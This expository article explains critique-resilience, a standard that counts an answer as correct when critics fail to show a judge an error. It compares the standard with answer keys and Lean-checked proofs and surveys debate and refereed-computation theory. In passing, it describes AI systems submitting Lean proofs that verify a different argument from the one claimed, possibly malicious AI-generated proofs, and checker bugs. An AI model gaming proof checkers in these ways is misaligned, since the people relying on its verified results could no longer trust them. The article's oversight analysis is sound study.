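# Judging answers that people cannot fully check: surviving criticism as a test of correctness

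## What it means to accept an answer because nobody has refuted it

Critique-resilience is a standard of correctness for answers that nobody can fully check. Under this standard, an answer counts as correct when determined critics have searched it for errors and failed to show a judge a specific one. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, where they proposed the standard as a way to compare AI systems on questions without a trusted answer.

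Accepting an answer because it has survived criticism is an old habit. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue, as they first did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. This process needs human attention, which is scarce. By DeMillo and Lipton's count, the AI company OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems.

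### Where end-to-end checking gives out

One false step can invalidate a proof, so a reader who wants to certify it has to check every step. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that verifying a long proof in a single pass may exhaust a reader's attention, knowledge and available time. This difficulty arose in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which presents a counterexample built with the help of language models. The argument was long and intricate, which made human review extremely tedious. Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of correctness, but they still missed some errors.

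The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic made the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no human-readable paper came with it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is 60,000 pages long. At twenty pages a working day, one person would need about twelve years to read it.

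Most long answers have no such machine check. In the same week, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Readers can find a place that looks wrong and point to it in a few hours, even though nobody can read all 940 pages in that time.

Marro and colleagues build on this difference, writing that "Falsification is cheaper than verification". A judge who cannot certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to decide whether one line follows from the line before it, once somebody has pointed out which line to check. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had one language model judge entire solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and also single alleged errors in such solutions. On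 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the model scored 0.68 on the entire solutions and 0.90 on the single errors. The difference is large, though it comes from one model, and a deliberately weak one.

### Critics, witnesses and a judge with a budget

A critic is a person or model that searches an answer for errors and produces critiques. A critique is a claim that the answer has one specific fault, along with a witness, which is a short piece of evidence that shows the fault. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test or a wrong sign in a named line. A judge (also called a "bounded verifier" in the literature) then rules on each critique alone, not on the rest of the answer. The judge works within a budget, which limits time, length and the number of exchanges, and can rule the critique upheld, rejected or unresolved.

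An answer is critique-resilient against a given set of critics, under a given judge and budget, if the procedure ends without an upheld critique that the answer is wrong or too obscure to check. The same answer can therefore be critique-resilient against three language models and a graduate student with an hour, but not against a specialist who spends a week on it. Marro and colleagues count this dependence as an advantage, since anyone can test the same answers against stronger critics later.

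The procedure may include a debate, in which two sides argue over an answer before a judge who knows less than they do. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers. The debate here is narrower, because the critic presses one alleged fault and the answer's author replies. Zhang and colleagues distinguish debate from consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. Theorists have proved guarantees for weak judges in some forms of debate.

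All this assumes a witness-admitting domain, a subject in which wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can check from a short excerpt. Much of mathematics and programming qualifies, but matters of taste do not. Marro and colleagues also exclude existence claims that come without a construction. If such a claim is false, no single counterexample refutes it, and the critic has to rule out every candidate. Marro and colleagues concede that only some domains have the property in full.

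A critique can allege three kinds of fault:

- **Incorrect answer.** The answer contains a specific error.
- **Ill-posed question.** The question is inconsistent, lacks something essential, or is ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. Two incompatible readings of it would be a witness. If the judge upholds the critique, the question is void and nobody loses.
- **Obscure answer.** The answer leaves out or blurs something the judge needs in order to check it within the budget, such as the justification of a major claim or the definition of a symbol. This counts against the answer.

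Without the rule on obscurity, the safest way to survive criticism would be to write unreadably. But an upheld critique of obscurity does not show that anything in the answer is false, so a true answer can fail because it is badly explained.

### A false factorisation

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The statement to prove is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for every real x ≥ −1. The offered proof is that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative on that range.

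A critic answers by setting x = 0. The left side is then 1 and the right side is (−1)(1)² = −1, so the two expressions are not equal. The value x = 0 is the whole witness, and a judge can check it in seconds without knowing where the factorisation came from, so the judge upholds the critique.

The statement is still true. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The critic has refuted the argument but not the conclusion. Refuting the conclusion would take a number x ≥ −1 at which the polynomial is negative. Whether the answer fails therefore depends on the question. If the task was to prove the statement, the answer is wrong because the proof is wrong. If the task was to say whether the statement holds, "yes" is right, though the reason given for it is bad. Errors in research papers can also leave the conclusions intact. Nie and colleagues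 ran their error-finding system on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions of all 11 held after revision.

If the author in this example replies with the correct factorisation, the answer still fails under the rules of Marro and colleagues, because a repair made during the debate confirms that the critic was right. If the critic had instead claimed that −1 is not a root of the polynomial, the judge would reject the critique, because −1 is a root. The proof would still be broken elsewhere, so a rejected critique shows only that one particular objection was wrong.

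Strictly by the definition, an unresolved critique leaves the answer standing, since only an upheld critique counts against it, but Marro and colleagues drop such cases from their benchmark. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe software that treated missing verdicts as negative ones. Their system sent 12 attempted proofs for an open problem in coding theory to three AI verifiers and would accept a proof only if all three approved. In 10 of the 12 cases, one verifier returned an error or unreadable output, which the software recorded as a vote against the proof. Those ten proofs could not have been accepted even if they were correct, and the operators could not tell this from the output.

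### How much survival is worth

When an answer survives criticism, we know only that these critics did not convince this judge of an error. The answer may have no errors, or the critics may have missed them, so survival is less conclusive than a valid witness, which proves that an error exists. Misses are fairly common. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the model GPT-5 checked 48 proofs of hard competition problems, all with critical errors, and passed 7 of them. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of an AI model writes proofs and another copy criticises them. On one research problem, the critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not support.

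Four quantities determine how much survival should count:

- p, the chance that the answer is right, before anyone criticises it;
- c, the chance that the critic finds an error if there is one;
- j, the chance that the judge upholds a valid critique;
- f, the chance that a right answer is wrongly rejected.

A right answer survives with probability 1 − f. A wrong one survives unless the critic finds the error and the judge accepts it, so with probability 1 − cj. The product cj is the detection rate. Bayes' rule then gives

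P(right, given survival) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − cj)].

If p = 0.6, c = 0.8, j = 0.9 and f = 0.05, then 60 of every 100 answers are right, and 57 of those survive. The critic finds flaws in 32 of the 40 wrong answers, and the judge upholds about 29 of those critiques, so about 11 wrong answers survive. This means 57 of about 68 survivors are right, or 84%. A better critic, with c = 0.95, raises this to 91%. A perfect critic raises it only to 93%, because the judge still rejects one valid critique in ten.

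If c is zero, surviving criticism does not support an answer, and the formula returns 0.59, slightly less than the initial 0.6. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. In their example, a conference schedule must meet J requirements and an organiser checks one at random. A schedule that violates any of them then has at least a 1/J chance of failing, however cleverly someone defends it.

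The starting chance p matters just as much. Right answers are rare on open problems, and with p = 0.1 and the other values as before, a surviving answer is right with probability 0.27. An expert would have to read between three and four survivors for each right one. Nie and colleagues measure the expert's workload by this number, which is the reciprocal of the probability. Their system caught 58% of wrong solutions on research-level problems while rejecting 5% of right ones. At those rates, with p = 0.6, a surviving solution is right with probability 0.77. The real figure is probably a little lower, since they set the rejection threshold using the same solutions they scored.

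The definition of Marro and colleagues takes f to be zero, because it requires a judge who never upholds an invalid witness. Real judges sometimes do. In the example with 100 answers, about one in eleven rejected answers is right. Schmitt and colleagues also saw this kind of error on another problem, where the critic rejected at every stage a proof that the referees judged correct up to minor revisions. Raising c can also raise f. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. With c = 0.95 and f = 0.373, a surviving answer is right with probability 0.87 instead of 0.91, and more than a third of the right answers are rejected.

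### Critics who share blind spots

Adding critics can make survival stronger evidence, but shared blind spots limit the gain and each critic adds false alarms. If a second critic also finds 80% of errors, and misses them independently of the first, the pair finds 96%, and survival is worth 0.91 instead of 0.84. But if 15% of errors are undetectable by every critic of this type, adding critics can never raise the share found above 85%, and survival is never worth more than 0.86. If each of five such critics also has a separate 5% chance of persuading the judge to reject a right answer, 23% of right answers fail, and survival is worth 0.83, slightly less than with one critic.

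*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly AI models share their errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, deciding for each whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of effective independent votes is k / [1 + (k − 1)r]. Kohli found r = 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and a panel of any size equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The models were voting on short texts and were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people, so the numbers do not carry over to proofs. The 51 items are still the most relevant result for critics, because criticism fails only when every critic misses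 the error.

Mistakes in mathematics can also survive criticism. In ProofCouncil, the author and the critic were the same model, and two of the 21 outputs that human experts reviewed solved an easier problem than the one posed. Schmitt and colleagues note that a critic who misreads the question in the same way as the author is unlikely to object. Nie and colleagues report a mistake in a number theory paper that both its human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with language models, warns of a flawed lemma that both proposer and verifier accept. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving promising arguments to two or three models and asking what is wrong with them, but does not treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation.

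Using different critics can help a good deal. In the experiment of Xu and colleagues, Google's Gemini approved three attempts that OpenAI's GPT rejected, each claiming to settle the open problem. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert judged the three attempts, so we can't be certain GPT was right. The same model can also judge better when it doesn't remember earlier drafts. On one ProofCouncil problem, a critic that remembered them accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while a critic without that memory rejected all seven.

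### Which evidence measures what

Theory can put bounds on the detection rate cj under stated assumptions about critics and judge, but it cannot give the rate at which a tired person makes mistakes. Tests with a known number of errors measure c, and also f if the testers include sound answers. Experiments on judges measure j and the judge's share of f, provided the experimenters have an answer key that the judges do not see.

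On a benchmark without an answer key, we can measure only the share of answers that survive criticism. That share is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − cj), where p is the share of answers that are right, f is the chance that a right answer is rejected, and cj is the detection rate, the chance that a wrong answer is rejected. One measurement can't determine all four unknowns. If f is 0.05, a survival share of 68% fits p = 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.59, in which case 70% of the surviving answers are right. It fits p = 0.68 and a detection rate of 0.9 equally well, in which case 95% of them are right.

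The quantities j and f have definite values only if there is a fact about which critiques are valid, and studies of expert agreement bear on whether there is. The public record of long proofs shows how long errors lasted before somebody caught them. Errors that nobody has caught are missing from that record, so it can give an upper limit on c for the early readers but not a lower limit. For a new question, p is still an estimate based on answers to similar questions.

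## How this differs from answer keys and machine-checked proofs

Surviving criticism is a fallback for when no better test is available. If somebody already knows the right answer, an examiner can compare a new answer with it, and if somebody has written a proof in Lean, a program can check it. Both methods can certify that an answer is right, which surviving criticism never does. But the examiner has to trust a reference answer that may be wrong, and the program checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which somebody may have written incorrectly.

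### Answer keys

An answer key is a list of reference answers that examiners trust in advance. A grader (a person, a language model or a set of fixed rules) marks an answer right if it is equivalent to the reference. The grader usually checks only the final answer, so a right answer passes even if its reasoning is as bad as the false factorisation of the polynomial.

Answer keys are quick to use, and they can catch mistakes that critics would miss. In one physics question, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals. The question asked for the sum of the numbers, which is 192. A critic who misread the question the same way would have accepted the model's answer, but it does not match the key.

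This example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by physicists at Yale University. An answer key works only if the question has one definite answer, the key gives the right answer, and the grader recognises a right answer in an unfamiliar form. Ansari and colleagues tested these conditions on six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist mostly of exercises and exam problems from public sources. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of a general test called Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (problems from current research).

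On four of the benchmarks, the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol to a total of 250 questions. The auditors gave these questions to physics PhD students. A reviewer first decided whether the question was well posed and the reference answer right. If either was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error, whatever the model had answered. Otherwise, the reviewer checked the model's answer and recorded a grader error if it was right or a model error if it was wrong.

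| Benchmark | Cases | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, 148 of the 152 rejections were not the model's fault. Some of the grader errors are trivial. PHYBench's rule-based grader gave the model no credit for answering that the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. Some of the reference answers are obviously wrong. One question in HLE-Physics asks for a ratio of the form (1 − cos α)/(1 − cos β), and its reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. Anyone can see this without solving the problem, so a short witness can refute an answer key just as it can refute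 an answer.

The reviewers' verdicts are uncertain. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose different labels for 56 of them, so a third person decided those. In 34 of the 56, the first two disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, about one in nine of the cases with two reviewers, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model, which could have biased them all in the same direction.

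### What the corrected scores mean

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, averaged over four attempts per question, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The number of accepted answers fell, from 382 out of 808 on 202 questions to 365 out of 464 on 116 questions. The score rose because the auditors removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the run they audited. Removing defective questions is right, but it makes the new score depend heavily on those 86 verdicts. On PHYBench, most of the increase came from better grading, and accepted answers rose from 106 out of 400 to 314 out of 348.

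CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. Experts examined all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them, and found defects in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

The CritPt figures need more careful comparison because almost everything changed between the two measurements. The company Artificial Analysis had scored GPT-5.6-Sol at 32.3% on all 70 challenges, averaged over five attempts. Ansari and colleagues had specialists for only 56 of the challenges. These specialists derived their own reference solutions because the official ones are not public, and the auditors graded four new attempts with a different grader. Under these conditions, the model scored 82.6% on the original questions. The specialists then repaired 19 questions and dropped two, which raised the score to 87.5% on the remaining 54.

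Repairs and exclusions therefore account for only about five points of the increase. The choice of challenges can't explain the rest, because even if the model had failed all 14 unaudited challenges, its 82.6% on the other 56 would still give it 66% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the grading, which fits what they found on PHYBench. But the new attempts and new reference solutions could also have contributed, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

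On the four benchmarks where reviewers saw only rejected answers, the audit also couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked right. The graders had accepted answers to 252 other questions, and nobody audited those. A wrong answer passes if the key contains the same mistake, which could easily happen when the model has learned from the public material used to write the key. If one in ten of the accepted answers were wrong, there would be about 25 model errors beyond the 12 that the reviewers found. So the audit is strong evidence that right answers are rejected because of errors in the keys, but we can't use it to estimate how many wrong answers are accepted.

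### What Lean checks

A machine-checked proof relies on logical rules instead of an answer key and a grader. The author, a person or a model, first writes the theorem's statement as code. Most of the definitions it needs come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it. The author then writes the proof, usually as commands that Lean expands into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the chain only if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

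Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a finished proof should need at most three standard axioms. Any other axiom on the list means the author has assumed something extra or skipped part of the proof.

If the kernel works as intended and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however the author found the argument. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot establish whether the statement is the intended one. It also advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and to check them more strictly than a colleague's honest attempt. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed what to ask about such a proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog:

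1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

A formal statement can contain a small mistake. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

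A Lean expert can spot the zero in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Late in 2026 Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to read its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

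A formal proof can be too large for a reader's computer to compile. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked Buzzard to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

Even code that compiles may prove something other than its title suggests. An author can name any statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the natural numbers so that an easy theorem looks like a famous one. The remedy is to write the intended statement in a separate file, using only Mathlib's definitions, and have a program compare it with what the code proves.

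Bugs in proof checkers are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it, because the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

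Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the rival system Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, offers some counterevidence. An AI-assisted search found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these bugs were found by deliberately looking for them, not in a proof that anyone had relied on.

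Lean has since added stronger checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, which comes with a proof that it accepts only proofs consistent with set theory. Lean's ordinary kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause trouble, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, as con-ron. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI model try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked.

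### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard posted his four questions, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which raised all of them. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied only by a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, more than four times the length that Landymore reported, and he did not publish it. He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

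The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying the proof on all four points.

The two-line formal statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved this statement. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

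Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five main theorems (the hypothesis itself and four related ones) depend only on the three standard axioms, and that the project's Mathlib files match the official ones byte for byte. Nanoda checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one construction in it. Sutherland recorded this as a missing verdict, not a rejection. Xu and colleagues' software failed to make that distinction.

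Maier mentions a further check that uses Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formal proof of the equivalence to prove Robin's inequality, and the result also passed the comparison tool. Robin's inequality uses much simpler definitions, so someone who is unsure whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly can check the meaning of the inequality instead.

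As a result, people have to read and judge only two lines and the definitions behind them, rather than 17 million lines. They judge those in the ordinary way, relying on the fact that experts have looked for a fault and found none. Even a machine-checked proof therefore relies on surviving criticism, but only for a text short enough to read in full.

Certification does not explain the proof. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao places this proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Readers often learn methods from an ordinary proof that they can use elsewhere, but with this one they will have to wait until somebody extracts the ideas. Alpöge does expect the argument can be made much simpler.

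### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

More often, a Lean proof accompanies a written one. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean may not have verified the written argument, though readers may assume it has. They distinguish producing any Lean proof of a theorem, with the written proof as a starting point, from translating the written argument faithfully, lemma by lemma. Giving an AI system credit whenever its code compiles encourages it to do only the first.

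In their simplest example, they gave a chatbot the false factorisation of the polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation instead, and the code compiled. In another example, the written proof correctly shows that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A by rewriting A in terms of its eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof instead adds up the squares of the entries of A. That argument also works, but Lean did not verify the written one.

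The same thing happened in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released a paper and Lean code together. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and an operator N that differentiates in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F and its derivatives up to order m can take. The paper has

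‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest result in the Lean code is

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

Here C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which splits F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by about |k|ᵐ. If we control m + 4 derivatives of F, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms of the final sum shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions that is just fast enough for the sum to converge. The Lean proof uses a bound whose terms shrink faster, like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

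The written proof may still be correct despite the mismatch. The sum with 1/|k|³ does converge, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the proof is right. The Lean code still proves the main theorem. But anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives has to rely on the written argument, which needs criticism as much as any other. In a second case, an estimate for the pressure, the Lean bound contains an extra quantity and is hard to compare with the written version.

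Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it implies little about any particular lemma. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare Lemma 8.6 with its Lean counterpart, the model found the missing derivative in less than four minutes. A critic can point to a mismatch like this by quoting two formulas, and a judge can check it without following either proof.

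### How much formal checking can cover

Marro and colleagues consider machine checking as an alternative to their own standard and call it "powerful but domain-limited". They argue that it gives strong guarantees where it applies but does not cover tasks with an informal or incomplete specification. They add that people who use formal tools still have to understand how the tools behave and make sure the inputs are well specified.

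The range of mathematics that can be formally checked grew enormously in 2026. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In May a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 textbooks, and De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines. Ordinary research papers can now be checked too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

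This weakens the case for critique-resilience in mathematics, the only subject in which Marro and colleagues tested it. For many mathematical questions, it's now reasonable to ask for a Lean proof instead of a debate. But many answers still come without one. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code.

The point about specifications has held up much better. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the Xena post reports that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that a hurried one would probably do lasting damage.

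Outside mathematics, the main difficulty is often that the question is not fully specified. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without giving the formula for the energy. Physicists commonly use two conventions for that formula, and the results differ by a factor of four. To put the question into Lean, somebody would have to choose a convention, and Lean could not check whether the question's author meant the same one. A critic can show a judge the ambiguity by computing the energy under both conventions.

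### The three standards compared

| | Answer key | Machine-checked proof | Surviving criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The final answer matches the reference | The formal statement follows from the axioms | These critics did not convince this judge of an error within the budget |
| What we have to trust | The question, the reference answer and the grader | The formal statement, its definitions and the checker | The critics' ability to find errors and the judge's ability to recognise them |
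| What people have to check | Each question and its reference answer | The statement and its definitions, which can run from two lines to thousands | One alleged error at a time |
| How a wrong answer can pass | The reference contains the same mistake | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the proof exploits a bug | Every critic misses the error, or the judge rejects a valid critique |
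| How a right answer can fail | The reference is wrong, or the grader does not recognise an equivalent answer | Nobody has managed to write a formal proof, or the checker does not support part of it | The judge upholds an invalid critique, or the explanation is too obscure |
| What a pass leaves open | Whether the reasoning is sound | Whether an accompanying written proof is correct | Whether the answer contains an error that nobody has found |
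| Where it works | Questions with one known final answer | Claims that somebody can state and prove formally | Subjects where a short excerpt can expose an error |

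## What theory says a weak judge can decide

Logicians have a precise version of the idea that a statement is right if it withstands attack. In game semantics, one player defends a statement and another attacks it. Where the statement says "for every n", the attacker chooses n, and where it says "there is an m", the defender chooses m. Once they have made all the choices, the players check the simple fact that remains, such as whether a particular number is prime. Paul Lorenzen introduced games of this kind in the late 1950s to characterise logical validity, and Jaakko Hintikka later used them to define truth. In Hintikka's version, a statement is true when its defender has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the attacker does.

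Winning every game so far is much weaker evidence than having a winning strategy. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. If forty attackers each try a different number from 0 to 39, they all lose. A forty-first attacker who tries 40 wins, because the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The defender won the first forty games without having a winning strategy. Critique-resilience likewise depends only on the games that critics played. Theorems about debate concern winning strategies, so they describe what a weak judge could decide if both sides made the best possible moves.

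### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a client pays two servers to run the same computation of a million steps, and they return different results. The client could rerun the computation, but that is the work it wanted to avoid. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that the client can identify the right result with very little work, as long as at least one server is honest. With two servers, the client acts as a judge:

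1. Both servers start from the same input, so they agree on the state of the machine (everything in its memory) at step 0. They disagree about the state at step 1,000,000.
2. The judge asks both for the state at the midpoint, step 500,000.
3. If they agree there, the second half contains a disputed step. If they disagree, the first half does.
4. The judge halves the disputed stretch again and again until one step is left, and then carries out that step.

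Suppose one server made its first error at step 700,000, and all its later states are wrong too. The search then goes as follows:

| Round | Midpoint | Do the servers agree there? | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,500 to 750,000 |
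| 10 | 700,194 | No | 699,218 to 700,194 |
| 20 | 700,000 | No | 699,999 to 700,000 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take 30 rounds. At the end, both servers agree on the state at step 699,999 but disagree on the next one, so the judge only has to run that one step to see which server is wrong.

The memory may be too large to send, so the servers send a short fingerprint of each state, computed with a hash function. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the final check, in which the judge asks one server for a record of the memory that the disputed step reads and writes, and uses it to compute the next fingerprint. The judge would accept a false record only if two different memory contents had the same fingerprint, and a good hash function makes such pairs practically impossible to find. The judge's work grows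 only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the size of the memory. This is little enough work that some systems now use the procedure to settle disputes with money at stake.

The judge in this procedure never needs to understand the computation, but at least one server must be honest. If both servers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute to settle. Questioning two competing servers can also work better than questioning one more closely. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) let a learner question two competing parties, one of them honest, about an AI model that the learner cannot inspect. The learner judged the model far more accurately than it could have with similar resources and only one party to question.

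### Debate with a judge of limited power

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked which questions a debate could settle in principle. They modelled the debaters as having unlimited computing power and the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists usually use polynomial time to model a feasible amount of work.

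On its own, a weak judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may offer a witness x, the judge can settle any question where "yes" has a short, easily checked proof. If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that works against every y?" This exchange is a two-move game of the kind Lorenzen and Hintikka studied. Each extra move appears to let the same judge settle harder questions.

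Irving and colleagues proved that, for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer by judging a debate of polynomial length, if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and counting exponentially many objects when each one is easy to check.

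One of their examples is counting primes, which also works by halving. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25:

- Bob asks her to split the count. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are 10. Bob picks the second range.
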